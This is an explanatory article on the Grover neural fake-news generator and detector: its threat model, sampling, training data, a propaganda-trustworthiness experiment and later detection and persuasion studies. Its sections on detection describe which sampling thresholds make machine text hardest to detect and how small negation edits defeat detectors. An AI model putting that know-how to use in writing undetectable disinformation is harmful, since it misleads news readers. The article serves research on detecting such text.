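# Grover and the finding that readers trusted machine-written propaganda more

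## What was Grover, and how did it write a news article?

Grover is a program that writes news articles and detects machine-written ones, built by a team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit in Seattle. In an experiment, paid raters scored its versions of propaganda articles as more trustworthy than the human-written originals, but not as more trustworthy than real news. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) describes the program, the rating experiment and a series of detection tests. The paper went online in May 2019, and the team presented it at the end of that year at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

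As far as Zellers and colleagues knew, humans wrote most online disinformation at the time. They expected that to change once programs could produce convincing articles on demand. They used the term "neural fake news" for deceptive articles that a language model writes in the form of real news. On the project page, *Grover* (2019), the team says it aimed to detect such articles reliably, which it thought required building a good generator of them first. "We have to be one step ahead of potential misuse," Yejin Choi, the professor who led the project, told GeekWire. A few months earlier, the AI company OpenAI had announced a text generator called GPT-2 and withheld the full version for fear of the same misuse.

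A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict the next piece of it. The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the product of these probabilities along a document x of N tokens is the probability of the whole document:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_N | x₁ … x_{N−1})

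Grover writes by drawing a token according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. The model computes only how likely a sentence is given the text before it, so nothing in this procedure checks whether a statement is true.

### The threat model

Zellers and colleagues borrowed their method from computer security, where researchers first write down what an attacker wants and can do (a threat model) and then design defences against it. They set up a two-player game.

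The adversary wants false stories with particular attributes. Someone who earns money from advertising needs stories that spread, and a propagandist needs stories that promote a specific message, so random fluent text is of little use to either. The stories also have to look real to human readers and to any automatic filter.

The verifier, for instance a social media platform, tries to tell real stories from fake ones. It has as much real news as it likes but only a few fake stories from any one adversary. This imbalance reflects how platforms worked. When a platform blocked an account, it could learn from that account's stories, but a new account had posted almost nothing to learn from.

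The paper limits the game to deliberately false news articles written from scratch. It leaves out fake comments, conversational bots, fabricated images, and true articles in which an adversary changes a few sentences. That last attack takes so little effort that I don't think it should be ignored, and the paper lists it among the threats that other researchers should study.

An adversary can change a few sentences of a true article with almost no effort. The verifier's job is also narrower in the main tests, where it has to decide whether a human or a machine wrote an article, not whether the article is true.

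### Five fields in one model

GPT-2 could already write realistic text in 2019, but it was hard to control. People usually typed an opening and let the model continue. Zellers and colleagues objected that this was a crude way to get a particular article and left a human-written opening in the text, which could distort later detection tests.

Their alternative uses the structure that news articles already have. Besides its body, an article has metadata: the web domain that published it, the date, the authors and the headline. Grover treats all five fields as one joint distribution,

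p(domain, date, authors, headline, body),

so that the program can fill in any field on the basis of the others. The domain stands in for house style, and the headline largely fixes the subject. The name is a loose acronym of "Generating aRticles by Only Viewing mEtadata Records", and it describes the rating experiment well. When Grover "rewrote" a propaganda article, it never received the body of the original. It received the metadata and composed a new body to go with them, then a new headline.

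The order of the fields poses a problem. A language model works from left to right, so the simplest design would always put the fields in the same order: domain, date, authors, headline, body. But if the adversary has a headline and no author, a model that has only seen authors before headlines would have to add up the probabilities over every possible author to use the headline properly, which would take far too much computation. Training the model on every possible order would solve this, but the model would then have to learn 5! = 120 orders.

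Grover marks the start and end of each field with a pair of special tokens specific to that field. For each training article, the program splits the fields at random into two groups, sorts each group into the standard order, and places one group after the other. The five fields can be split in 2⁵ = 32 ways, but these produce only 27 different sequences because six of the splits give the standard order. The model then learns to predict the tokens of the whole sequence.

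During training, the program drops each field with a probability of 10 percent, and drops everything except the body with a probability of 35 percent, so that Grover also learns to write when some or all of the metadata is missing.

To produce a field, the program lines up the known fields in the standard order, adds the token that opens the wanted field, and lets the model write until it produces the token that closes it. The paper works through an anti-vaccine article. The adversary supplies a domain, a date and a headline, which might be "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism", and the program runs three times:

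| Run | Fields in the context | Field that Grover writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | domain, date, headline | body |
| 2 | domain, date, headline, body | authors |
| 3 | domain, date, authors, body | a new headline |

The third run matters because an adversary's own headline may be clumsy or wrong for the outlet. Grover bases the new headline on the finished article and the style of the domain.

GeekWire gave the public version of Grover the headline "Microsoft reportedly in talks to purchase Nintendo" and called the resulting article "eerily realistic". The article has a date, a byline, a price of about $60 billion and a line saying that neither company could be reached. It reports that Microsoft's shares rose 4.6 percent and Nintendo's 5.9 percent, then says in the next sentence that both jumped more than 10 percent. It later says that Microsoft prefers to stay away from hardware and gives the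 Xbox console as the "classic example". Each sentence sounds like business news, but the article contradicts itself, as one would expect from a program that models which words tend to follow which.

### Choosing each token

The model produces probabilities, and a separate rule turns them into text. Rules that search for the most probable text overall work well in translation, where the input determines most of the output, but they produce degenerate text in open-ended writing. Sampling from the full list of probabilities has the opposite problem, because the vocabulary contains thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together come up fairly often.

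Grover mostly uses nucleus sampling, also called top-p. Ari Holtzman, one of Grover's makers, had introduced the method with other colleagues that same year. The program ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold p, and draws the next token from those.

In an invented example, a model gives the next word after "The senator voted against the" these probabilities: "bill" 0.50, "measure" 0.25, "plan" 0.15, "motion" 0.06, and all other tokens together 0.04. With p = 0.90, nucleus sampling keeps "bill", "measure" and "plan" and scales their probabilities up to a total of 1, so "bill" rises to about 0.56. With p = 0.96, it also keeps "motion". If the model instead gave one token a probability of 0.97, that token would be the only candidate under either threshold. The older top-k rule keeps a fixed number of candidates, however the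 probabilities are spread. In early trials, Zellers and colleagues found that nucleus sampling produced better text than top-k, and that this text was harder to detect.

The rating experiment used p = 0.96, so Grover chose each token only from the most likely candidates, which together held about 96 percent of the probability. Without this cutoff, an article of 500 tokens would include around 20 from the unlikely remainder, and any one of them could make the text that follows less coherent. The cutoff also leaves a statistical trace that a detector can use.

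### RealNews

No large collection of news articles with metadata existed, so the team made one, called RealNews. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and kept only those from the 5,000 news domains that Google News indexed. A software library extracted the body and metadata from each page. According to the instructions in the *realnews* folder of the project's code, this job used roughly 15 rented machines with 72 processors each, and a later pass removed duplicates. RealNews contains 120 gigabytes of uncompressed text.

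Grover's training articles come from web pages that Common Crawl saved between December 2016 and March 2019, though many of the articles were published earlier. The test articles were published in April 2019, so the model could not have seen them.

The team told the paper's reviewers that it had trained Grover only on truthful, human-written news and had excluded propaganda websites. If so, the training data contained nothing from Infowars or Natural News, two of the five sites behind the propaganda in the experiment, and Grover would tend to write articles for their headlines in the style of the ordinary press. This may help explain why readers trusted its versions more. The paper's description of the corpus mentions the Google News index but no further exclusion.

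"Truthful" is too strong a word for RealNews, which is better understood as whatever a few thousand news sites had put on the web. The filter accepts or rejects whole domains, and no step checks an article's claims. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2023), Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of a RealNews sample, to see which documents a model predicts well only if it has trained on them. Reuters was the largest single source in their sample. The sample also included television listings, United Nations documents in several languages, a recipe for pork soup, and near-identical notices about stock options, one of them for contracts expiring in February 2014. Another source was Hot Air, a commentary site that often quotes other outlets.

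The corpus, RealNews, has been used for longer than the model. Within months, *Megatron-LM* (2019), a project to train very large language models across many processors, had combined it with Wikipedia, a collection of stories and a collection of general web pages. *MEGATRON-CNTRL* (2020), a system for writing stories, started from models trained on the same four sources and gives their total size as 174 gigabytes. If RealNews went in whole, it made up more than two thirds of that. In *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), which describes a model with 530 billion parameters, RealNews made up only 9 percent of the training mix, or 21.9 billion tokens. *SynthesizRR* (2024) used the corpus in a way closer to Grover's. A language model rewrites retrieved RealNews articles in a mocking, partisan tone, and the results are used to train a classifier that detects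 political bias.

C4, a very large cleaned set of web pages for training language models, has a "realnewslike" variant that is better known than RealNews, the dataset it is based on. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for C4* lists the variant at about 13.8 million pages. It keeps the C4 pages whose domains are on the RealNews list, so it uses RealNews's choice of outlets but none of its files. Anyone can download it. Downloading RealNews requires the University of Washington's *Application to download RealNews dataset*, whose terms allow only research and education and forbid sharing the data.

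### Size, fit and cost

Grover is a Transformer, the standard type of neural network for language, and has the same architecture as GPT-2. The team trained three sizes. Grover-Base has 12 layers and 124 million parameters (the learned numbers that determine the model's predictions), Grover-Large has 24 layers and 355 million, and Grover-Mega has 48 layers and 1.5 billion, as many as the largest GPT-2. All three can process and generate passages of up to 1,024 tokens.

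The paper measures how well they predict real articles by their perplexity, which for a text of N tokens is

perplexity = (1 / p(x))^(1/N).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent, on average, to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Grover-Mega reached 8.7 on the bodies of the April 2019 articles when it had the full metadata. Larger models did better, and having the metadata lowered perplexity by 0.6 to 0.9 points.

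The training data made a much larger difference. Grover-Base and Grover-Large had perplexities more than 5 points lower than the GPT-2 models of the same size and design. Zellers and colleagues suggest that this is because GPT-2 had trained on many kinds of web page besides news. The comparison favours Grover, since the test consists of the kind of text it trained on, and perplexity does not measure whether readers will believe an article. Still, the two gaps suggest that the metadata help prediction a little and are mainly useful for letting a user request a particular article.

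Training Grover-Mega took two weeks on 256 cores of Google's TPU chips, which are processors made for machine learning. The model went through the corpus about 20 times. At $0.30 per core-hour, the training cost about $25,800 (256 cores × 336 hours × $0.30), though the paper's figure is $25,000. Collecting the data cost another $10,000 in computing credits.

Zellers and colleagues concluded that real-world adversaries could easily do the same. Their $35,000 figure covers the scrape and one successful training run, but not salaries, failed attempts or expertise. The project's code repository, *Grover* (2019), also warns that training requires "a large TPU pod", a linked cluster of these chips. This was a real obstacle for a lone prankster in 2019, but even several times $35,000 would have been a small expense for a state or a well-funded propaganda outfit.

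## Did readers trust machine-written propaganda more?

Raters in the team's experiment found machine-written propaganda more trustworthy. Human propaganda averaged 2.19 out of 3, and Grover's rewrites averaged 2.42. But the raters judged only whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, and the rewrites probably scored higher because they sounded like ordinary news.

### The experiment

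Zellers and colleagues compared four classes of article, with 100 articles in each. The human news came from seven mainstream outlets: the Guardian, Reuters, the New York Times, the Atlantic, USA Today, the Huffington Post and NBC News. The human propaganda came from Breitbart, Infowars, WND, Big League Politics and Natural News. Grover-Mega, at p = 0.96, used the metadata from both kinds of article to write the machine news and machine propaganda.

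The raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Three of them rated each article, so each class received 300 ratings on each of these questions:

| | Question | Score of 3 | Score of 2 | Score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | "Is the style of this article consistent?" | It sounds like an article from an online news source | Some sentences are awkward or strange | It "reads like it's written by a madman" |
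| Content | "Does the content of this article make sense?" | It reads coherently | The author's meaning is unclear in places | The rater has almost no idea what the author means |
| Trustworthiness | "Does the article read like it comes from a trustworthy source?" | It could come from a news source the rater would trust | "Something seems a bit fishy" | It seems to come from an unreliable source |

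Both averages for propaganda are closer to 2 than to 3, so even the rewrites often seemed a bit fishy. The rise of 0.23 points is equivalent to 23 of every 100 ratings going up by one step. The difference was statistically significant at p = 0.01, which means that if raters trusted both kinds equally, chance alone would produce a gap this large in about one of every hundred experiments. The paper does not say whether this calculation allowed for the likely similarity among the three ratings of each article. If it did not, the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests.

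Readers rated Grover's propaganda as more trustworthy than human-written propaganda, but they rated its ordinary news below human-written news. A good explanation has to account for both results.

The experiment did not test whether the articles fooled anyone, even though the paper's heading for it is "Humans are Easily Fooled by Grover-written Propaganda". The raters did not say whether they believed the claims, would share the article, or had changed their opinion because of it. None of the three questions about quality covered who or what had written the article. The paper also does not report how often the three raters of an article agreed, although a reviewer had pointed out the omission.

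### The choice of propaganda sites

That reviewer, one of three who reviewed Zellers and colleagues' paper for NeurIPS, also called the choice of sites "at least controversial". The list mixed sites that spread misinformation with sites that had strong political affiliations, seemingly on the right. The reviewer asked why it included no sites from the extreme left.

The team replied that it had used only sites whose affiliations led them to spread disinformation, and that the list did include an extreme-left site, Natural News. That description is odd, because the Natural News article that the paper reprints attacks water fluoridation and advertises a mouthwash from the site's own shop, neither of which is distinctively left-wing. The final version of the paper kept the same five sites but dropped the phrase about political affiliations and described them as sites that had spread misinformation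 or propaganda.

The classification also applied to whole sites, and the team does not report checking individual articles, so some of the "propaganda" may have been accurate. The raters' politics could matter too, since a regular Breitbart reader might have trusted the originals more than the rewrites, but the paper gives no breakdown by political view.

### Did Grover improve the propaganda or only its style?

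The same reviewer suggested that the scores may have been higher because raters paid more attention to style than to content. The style and trustworthiness scores followed the same pattern for news and for propaganda. If so, a person who rewrote propaganda in the style of the New York Times would also raise its score. Propaganda sites might choose not to do this because their readers expect something else.

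The team replied that its questions separated style from content, and that raters found news in a propaganda style less trustworthy but found the content of human and machine propaganda equally sensible. This comes close to accepting the reviewer's explanation, because if the content scores were equal, style is the obvious possible cause of the difference. The reply left the reviewer more concerned, because the trustworthiness question was about an article's source, and a rater can recognise the style of a mainstream outlet without considering any of its claims.

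The answer options also separated style and content less cleanly than the team suggested. An article got full marks for style if it sounded like online news, so the style score partly measured how closely the article resembled news writing. The content question asked whether the rater could follow the article, not whether its claims were plausible. Equal content scores therefore mean raters found the two versions about equally easy to follow.

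A difference in style would also explain the result for real news. A Guardian article already has the newspaper's style, so Grover could hardly improve it and could easily introduce mistakes. Grover could improve the style of an Infowars article more, especially if its training data really excluded propaganda sites.

Raters could be generous about the mistakes. The paper includes a Guardian article about Theresa May's planned "festival of Britain", which risked offending people in Ireland because it fell on the centenary of partition. In Grover's version, written for the same headline, the festival becomes a conference. The text contains an invented quotation in which a Conservative MP praises May for the "ethnic profiling of Remainers", and later a proposal to close Britain's borders for a week. Grover's version got 3.0 for both style and content.

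### The fluoride article

The paper's example of rewritten propaganda began as a Natural News article from March 2019, "Don't drink the water: The dark side of water fluoridation". The original names Natural News in its first line, contains a series of rhetorical questions and relies heavily on a site called Waking Times. It also includes an advertisement for a colloidal silver mouthwash from the "Health Ranger Store" and an appeal to support the site by shopping there. Raters gave the original 1.7 for trustworthiness. Even without seeing the web address, a rater could tell which site had published the article and that the site was selling something.

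Grover's version scored 2.7. Its headline is "Fluoride in Your Water Isn't Healthy, Even When It's Recommended", and it has no advertisement. It attributes its main claims to the US Geological Survey, a government science agency, and gives percentages for tooth decay in Mississippi and Arizona. It is a poor article that opens by calling fluoride safe, repeats a whole sentence within one paragraph, and warns against "over-medicating the fluoride vaccine".

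The rewrite also makes a weaker case against fluoride. Natural News claims that there is "literally no evidence" that fluoride prevents cavities, while Grover writes that most studies have not produced alarming results. Some of the extra trust may therefore come from milder claims, which might be less useful to a propagandist who wants to frighten people about their water.

According to the example's caption, Grover wrote the article in the style of the Huffington Post, one of the seven outlets that represented real news in the experiment. But according to the main text, Grover wrote machine propaganda from the propaganda metadata, which would include the original web domain. The paper does not make clear whether the team changed the domain for all 100 rewrites or only for this one. The team's reply to the reviewers hints that it changed them all. In that reply, the team expected Grover's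 propaganda to score below the human version, as its news did, "were this desired". If so, the experiment compared propaganda sites with imitations of mainstream outlets, and a higher score for the imitations is not very surprising.

Zellers and colleagues did test another explanation, that Grover had ignored the headlines and written something harmless. They asked raters how well each article matched its headline, again on a scale from 1 to 3. Human propaganda averaged 2.85 and machine propaganda 2.64, so Grover mostly stayed on the subject but strayed more than the original writers. Zellers and colleagues do not specify whether raters saw the original headline or the new one that Grover had written to fit its own article. If raters saw the new one, a high score would be weak evidence that the article kept the original message.

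The experiment should have included a fifth class of article, in which people rewrote the same propaganda in a mainstream style. If those versions had also scored around 2.42, the gain would have come from the style, not from a machine writing them. The result would still matter, because a program can restyle thousands of articles for very little money. But without that comparison, the experiment does not show that Grover wrote more convincing propaganda than a person imitating a newspaper.

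### Later tests of recognition and credibility

Several later experiments tested whether readers can recognise machine-written news, not whether they trust it. *Automatic and Manual Detection of Generated News* (Bogaert, Descampe and colleagues, 2022) used the smallest version of Grover. Thirty unpaid participants each judged ten articles a week for four weeks, half written by people and half by Grover. *Analysis of a news generating tool in different contexts* (Bogaert, 2021) gives detailed results for the 1,200 judgements. Participants were correct about 71 percent of the time overall, but they identified only 65 percent of Grover's articles. They identified 73 percent of its articles on topics that arose after its training, such as Covid-19.

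The participants' reasons are relevant to the Grover ratings. All three people who judged one machine-written article about Barack Obama's healthcare website thought a person had written it, mainly because it expressed an opinion. Another article was judged human because its authors' names appeared at both the beginning and the end. Readers who rely on such signs are likely to trust a fluent imitation of a news story more than they should.

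Text from newer models is harder to recognise as machine-written. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 participants on articles by six language models. Participants rated separately whether a machine had written an article and whether its news was legitimate, and they could not reliably tell human from machine writing. This makes it easier for machine propaganda to pass as human, but is no reason to expect readers to trust it more.

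Direct comparisons of credibility have mostly found small differences, and not always in the machine's favour. The Decoder's *Users can't tell the difference between AI-generated and human fake news* reports an experiment by Bashardoust and colleagues in which 988 participants rated fake news by GPT-4 as slightly less accurate than fake news by humans. The experiment used 20 false stories about the Covid-19 pandemic, and about 12 percent of participants were willing to share either kind. The accuracy ratings go against the Grover finding, although the Grover raters judged the apparent source instead.

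Stefkovics and Gere (2026), in *Beliefs and Sharing Intentions of Human- and AI-Generated Fake News*, ran a broader test in 27 European countries. Each respondent saw eight short headlines about the war between Russia and Ukraine, four written by GPT-4 and four by people, with equal numbers of real and fake headlines. Respondents were less likely to believe or share the fake headlines, whether GPT-4 or a person had written them, and their responses to human and machine writing differed minimally. A headline leaves little room for the changes of tone and layout that probably helped Grover, so this result is roughly what we would expect if Grover's advantage came from style.

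The Grover raters also judged the articles without a label for machine authorship. The evidence is mixed on whether a label would have lowered the scores they gave. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"* (2026) reviews 47 studies of how readers respond when they learn that AI wrote a news article. Of the 28 studies that reported a usable result for credibility, most found no effect or one that depended on conditions such as the topic.

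AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence makes fake news more credible* describes early results from the NxtGenFake project, whose researchers found that AI-written propaganda used less varied persuasive techniques than human propaganda. Despite the headline, this finding compares texts and does not measure how much readers trusted them. Such comparisons can suggest why readers react as they do, but they cannot replace asking readers.

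### Does machine-written propaganda change opinions?

An early experiment with GPT-2 tested whether readers found machine-written news stories credible and whether the stories changed their opinions. Researchers asked people for their opinion of North Korea, then showed them a news story that one of three sizes of GPT-2 had continued from a one- or two-sentence opening. Afterward, participants gave their opinion again and rated the story's credibility. Many found the stories credible, but reading one did little to change their views.

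In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) ran a much closer comparison with the Grover experiment. They took six articles from covert propaganda campaigns probably backed by Iran or Russia. For each topic, they gave GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2, one or two sentences with the article's main point and three propaganda articles on other subjects as models of style. GPT-3 wrote three articles per topic. In December 2021, 8,221 US adults each read articles on two of the topics and said whether they agreed with the main point of each. Their answers on the other four topics, which they had not read about, served as the control.

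| What respondents had read | Share who agreed with the main point |
|---|---|
| No article on the topic | 24.4% |
| GPT-3 articles, all 18 | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, without two that missed the main point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from edited prompts | 46.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3 articles from edited prompts, best of three per topic | 52.7% |

Both kinds of propaganda changed readers' opinions substantially, at least immediately after reading, and the original was slightly more effective than unselected GPT-3 articles. The difference was no longer statistically significant after a person removed the two articles that missed the point or supplied better-written prompts. The 52.7 percent figure needs more caution because Goldstein and colleagues chose the best article on each topic by its score in the same survey, so some of those articles probably scored highly by chance.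 A propagandist would have to choose articles before seeing such scores.

The respondents also rated credibility by judging whether each article was trustworthy, aimed to report facts, was well written, and had a native English speaker as its author. GPT-3's articles did as well as the originals or better, which supports the Grover result to some extent. But the human articles were again a low standard, because they contained typing and grammar mistakes and only 38.7 percent of respondents found them trustworthy. More importantly, GPT-3's articles were slightly less persuasive than the originals despite their credibility ratings, so Grover's higher trustworthiness score cannot be treated as evidence that it changed readers' opinions.

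Both experiments used articles that researchers had produced for the purpose. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DC Weekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023 the site mostly copied articles from other outlets, largely the far-right site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. It then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite stories, many of them from Fox News and Russian state media, and published 2.4 times as many articles per day as in its busier period before the change.

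Wack and colleagues gave 880 American adults articles about Russia's invasion of Ukraine from either before or after the switch. PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* reports that the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they agreed with an article's main point or how credible they found the site. With 880 participants, the study could have missed a small difference, but its results show no sign of the higher trust that readers gave Grover's rewrites.

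The direction of the rewriting may be one reason. Grover seems to have taken articles from propaganda sites and made them sound like ordinary news. DC Weekly's operators often did the reverse. Some articles accidentally included notes from the model, which show that the operators had asked for a cynical tone towards the US government and NATO, or for a slant in favour of Republicans. If readers respond mainly to style, such rewriting probably would not make a site more credible.

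Recent work leaves little doubt that machine-written text can persuade. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), AI-written messages about policies moved readers' views by an average of 9.74 points on a 0-to-100 scale. Almost 95 percent of the participants who saw an AI label believed it, yet the label did not significantly reduce the effect. The messages were open political arguments rather than false news. AI wrote all of them, so the experiment cannot show whether human-written messages would have been more or less persuasive.

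## How well could Grover detect machine-written news, and does the result still hold?

In its main test, Grover-Mega distinguished human articles from its own with 91.6 percent accuracy. It had first trained on thousands of its own articles, and it did much worse when given only a few examples. Zellers and colleagues also concluded more broadly that the best defence against a generator is the generator itself, but later work mostly contradicts this. Detectors for current models are far more accurate than Grover was, though they still miss text from some new models.

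### The benchmark

The benchmark has 20,000 articles, half human-written and half machine-written. The detectors trained on 5,000 of each kind. The team used 2,000 more to choose settings and the remaining 8,000 for the test. A detector that guessed at random would be right half the time.

In the main version of the task, the detector gets a single article and labels it human or machine. In the paired version, it gets two articles with the same metadata and picks out the machine-written one. Every detector was much more accurate on pairs. But a platform that finds a suspicious article rarely has a human-written one with the same headline to compare it with, so the single-article scores matter more.

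To turn Grover into a detector, the team put a special token at the end of each article and added a small classifier that works from the model's internal state at that point. It adapted GPT-2 in the same way. It also tested BERT, a Google language model that people mainly use to classify text, and gave it extra training on RealNews. These are the results against Grover-Mega's articles, at whichever sampling threshold made each detector's job hardest:

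| Detector | Parameters | Accuracy on single articles |
|---|---|---|
| Grover-Mega | 1.5 billion | 91.6% |
| Grover-Large | 355 million | 79.5% |
| GPT-2 (larger of two sizes tested) | 355 million | 70.1% |
| BERT-Large | 340 million | 68.0% |

The paper's abstract gives 73 percent for the best rival, but no rival in the final results reaches that figure. An earlier version of the paper also gives 73 percent, so the number is probably left over from tests that the team later reran.

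More than half of Grover-Mega's lead over GPT-2 comes from its size. Grover-Large beat a GPT-2 model of the same size by 9.4 points, and the larger Grover-Mega added another 12.1. When a Grover detector was as large as the generator, it was right about 90 percent of the time. Accuracy fell below 81 percent when the generator was larger and rose above 98 percent when the detector was larger, so a platform would have more trouble detecting articles from an adversary with a larger model.

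The detector was also closely related to the generator. Both came from the same training run, the generator after 800,000 steps and the detector from a copy saved at 700,000. Zellers and colleagues said this kept the overlap between them small, but one reviewer of their paper could not see how. A platform facing an unknown generator would not have an earlier copy of it.

The 5,000 machine-written training examples are generous too, since under the team's own threat model the verifier has only a few stories from each adversary. A second test was closer to that situation. The team trained the detector on 16 to 256 articles from Grover-Mega and filled the rest of the 5,000 with articles from Grover-Large, a weaker model. The detector had no information about the adversary's sampling threshold. Its accuracy was about 78 percent, which is a more realistic figure for a new adversary than 92. Without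 the Grover-Large articles, accuracy stayed at around 50 percent, no better than guessing.

### Why detection worked

During training, Grover predicts each token from human text, but when it writes, it predicts each token from text it has produced itself. This mismatch is called exposure bias. One odd token makes the text slightly unlike anything in the training data, which makes the next prediction a little worse, and the errors build up.

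Zellers and colleagues looked for this effect by measuring perplexity at each position in an article. When Grover sampled from its full list of probabilities, its text had higher perplexity than human text, and the gap widened as the article went on. Nucleus sampling at p = 0.96 lowered the perplexity and slowed its growth.

But cutting off the unlikely tokens leaves a different trace, because human writers use unlikely words now and then and the program never does. Suppose that each token in a human article has a probability p of being among those the program would have kept. The probability that all n tokens in the article are among them is then pⁿ. At p = 0.96:

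0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 percent

0.96¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁸, or 2 in a billion billion

A person might well write 100 tokens without an unlikely one, but would almost never write 1,000 that way. A 1,000-token article with no unlikely tokens therefore almost certainly came from a machine.

The calculation assumes that Grover's probabilities match human writing and that each token is independent of the others, but neither assumption is quite true. The program also keeps whole tokens, so it usually keeps a little more than 96 percent of the probability. If the real share were 98 percent, the figure for 1,000 tokens would still be only about 2 in a billion, so the conclusion does not depend much on the exact share.

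To use this trace, a detector has to estimate which tokens the generator assigned low probability. Zellers and colleagues attribute Grover's advantage to its doing this very well, while BERT, which models text differently, does it less well. This is plausible, but the calculation shows only that a trace exists, not that the detector relied on it. A reviewer complained that the paper never really explained what the detector was picking up.

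An adversary therefore has to trade one kind of evidence for another, because a high threshold makes the text drift and a low one makes the missing words obvious. Detection was hardest at thresholds between about 0.94 and 0.98 (an earlier version of the paper gives 0.92 to 0.98). The propaganda that impressed readers in the rating experiment was generated at 0.96, which is within that range.

### Machine-written or false?

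The conference's metareview, which summed up the reviewers' opinions of Zellers and colleagues' paper, gave as its main objection that the paper risked confusing "fake text" with "fake news". The two differ because a program can write an accurate summary of a basketball game and a person can write lies. One reviewer traced the confusion to the verifier, whose stated goal differs from the task it was tested on.

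In the final version, the team added a passage about machine-generated real news. They also acknowledged that their detectors rely mainly on statistical features of the text, not on evidence, and suggested that future detectors should check claims. This is a fair account of what the detectors do. But the tests still measured only whether a person or a machine had written an article, and the team kept a title that presents the work as a defence against fake news.

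In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) retrained Grover-Mega's detector to tell false text from true text in two situations where an honest writer and a dishonest one might use the same tool.

In the first test, Grover's generator added a sentence to a CNN article by answering a question about it. People checked the answers, threw out the 29 percent that made no sense and labelled the rest true or false. The detector distinguished true answers from false ones with 71 percent accuracy. Always choosing the more common label would have given 51 percent, and a simple classifier that used only the length of the added sentence reached 56 percent, because false answers tended to be longer. The detector's accuracy fell to 62 percent on short false answers. It reached 83 percent when the task was instead to separate false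 machine-written answers from human-written ones.

In the second, a program altered New York Times articles by deleting some instances of "not" or "no" and inserting the same number elsewhere. It used GPT-2 to find places where the added words would sound natural. The detector's accuracy was 53 percent with two changes, hardly better than guessing, and 65 percent with six or ten. Journalists had still written almost all of the text, so there was very little machine style to find. This is close to the attack on true articles that Zellers and colleagues left out of their threat model.

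Schuster and colleagues also gave volunteers about 100 examples from each set. They scored the volunteers by F1, which combines the share of a person's flags that are right with the share of targets the person finds, and has a maximum of 1. On the added sentences, a volunteer who saw only the article scored 0.68, slightly below the detector's 0.71. A second volunteer, who could look things up, scored 0.84. The sample is only two people, but one would expect looking things up to help, since style contains little information about whether a claim is true.

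On articles with two changes, the detector scored 0.53, while people, who had the negations highlighted for them, scored 0.74. They recognised 91 percent of the real articles but only 59 percent of the altered ones. Schuster and colleagues reviewed the misses and found that the inserted word had changed the meaning in only 60 percent of them, so the rest were not really mistakes.

These results are consistent with the 92 percent figure. The same retrained detector was very good at finding machine text, recognising articles with a single machine-written sentence 95 percent of the time. Detecting machine text was useful against fake news in 2019 mainly because honest publishers rarely used language models to write whole articles, and it becomes less useful as they adopt the same tools. Axios' *Machine learning can't flag false news, new studies show* points out that programs can also adapt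 true stories for different audiences or turn statistics into accurate articles.

### Is a generator its own best detector?

Another reviewer summed up the detection result as "it takes a thief to catch a thief" and wanted to see it tested with other generators, each detecting the others' text. Grover did work on at least one other generator, GPT-2. Zellers and colleagues report 96 percent accuracy on GPT-2 text, and Schuster and colleagues got 90 percent on the largest GPT-2 without any retraining. These results show that Grover could detect another generator's text, but not that each generator is the best at detecting its own.

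OpenAI's results from 2019 contradict that claim for GPT-2. OpenAI built a detector from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that does not generate text and splits it into different tokens from GPT-2. The detector had 356 million parameters and recognised text by the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 about 95 percent of the time. It also consistently beat detectors of the same size built from GPT-2, whereas BERT had come last in the Grover tests. OpenAI suggested that models like RoBERTa have an advantage because they can use the words on both sides of a given word, while GPT-2 and Grover work from left to right.

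In *Authorship Attribution for Neural Text Generation*, Uchendu, Le and colleagues compared detectors on political news and on articles that eight generators wrote from the same headlines. On Grover's articles, Grover's detector had an F1 of 0.81 and a retrained RoBERTa had 0.89. Averaged over all eight generators, the scores were 0.75 and 0.97.

This comparison was not entirely fair, because RoBERTa, unlike Grover's detector, had trained on part of the new data. Uchendu and colleagues also had to use a version of the detector trained on only 5,000 examples, because a better version trained on 100,000 was not public. Even a small recurrent network, a much older and simpler design, scored 0.998 on Grover's articles after training on the new data. Training on recent examples of a generator's output seems to help a detector more than being related to the generator does.

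These tests also assume that the adversary publishes the model's output unedited. Small edits could be enough to change how Grover classifies the text.

### What 92 percent accuracy means in practice

Half of the articles in the benchmark were machine-written. On a real platform in 2019 the share would have been far lower, and this changes what a flag means. Suppose that 1 percent of 10,000 articles are machine-written and that the detector makes 8 percent errors on each kind:

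| | Articles | Flagged as machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 100 | 92 |
| Human-written | 9,900 | 792 |
| Total | 10,000 | 884 |

Only 92 of the 884 flags, about one in ten, are correct. The equal error rates are an assumption, because the paper gives a single accuracy figure. A platform could raise the detector's threshold to get fewer false alarms, but it would then miss more machine-written articles. Zellers and colleagues suggested that platforms scan news articles automatically, as YouTube does with videos, but wanted people to stay involved because of the danger of flagging real news. At these error rates, those people would have had to sort through about nine false alarms for every correct flag.

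### Detectors for current models

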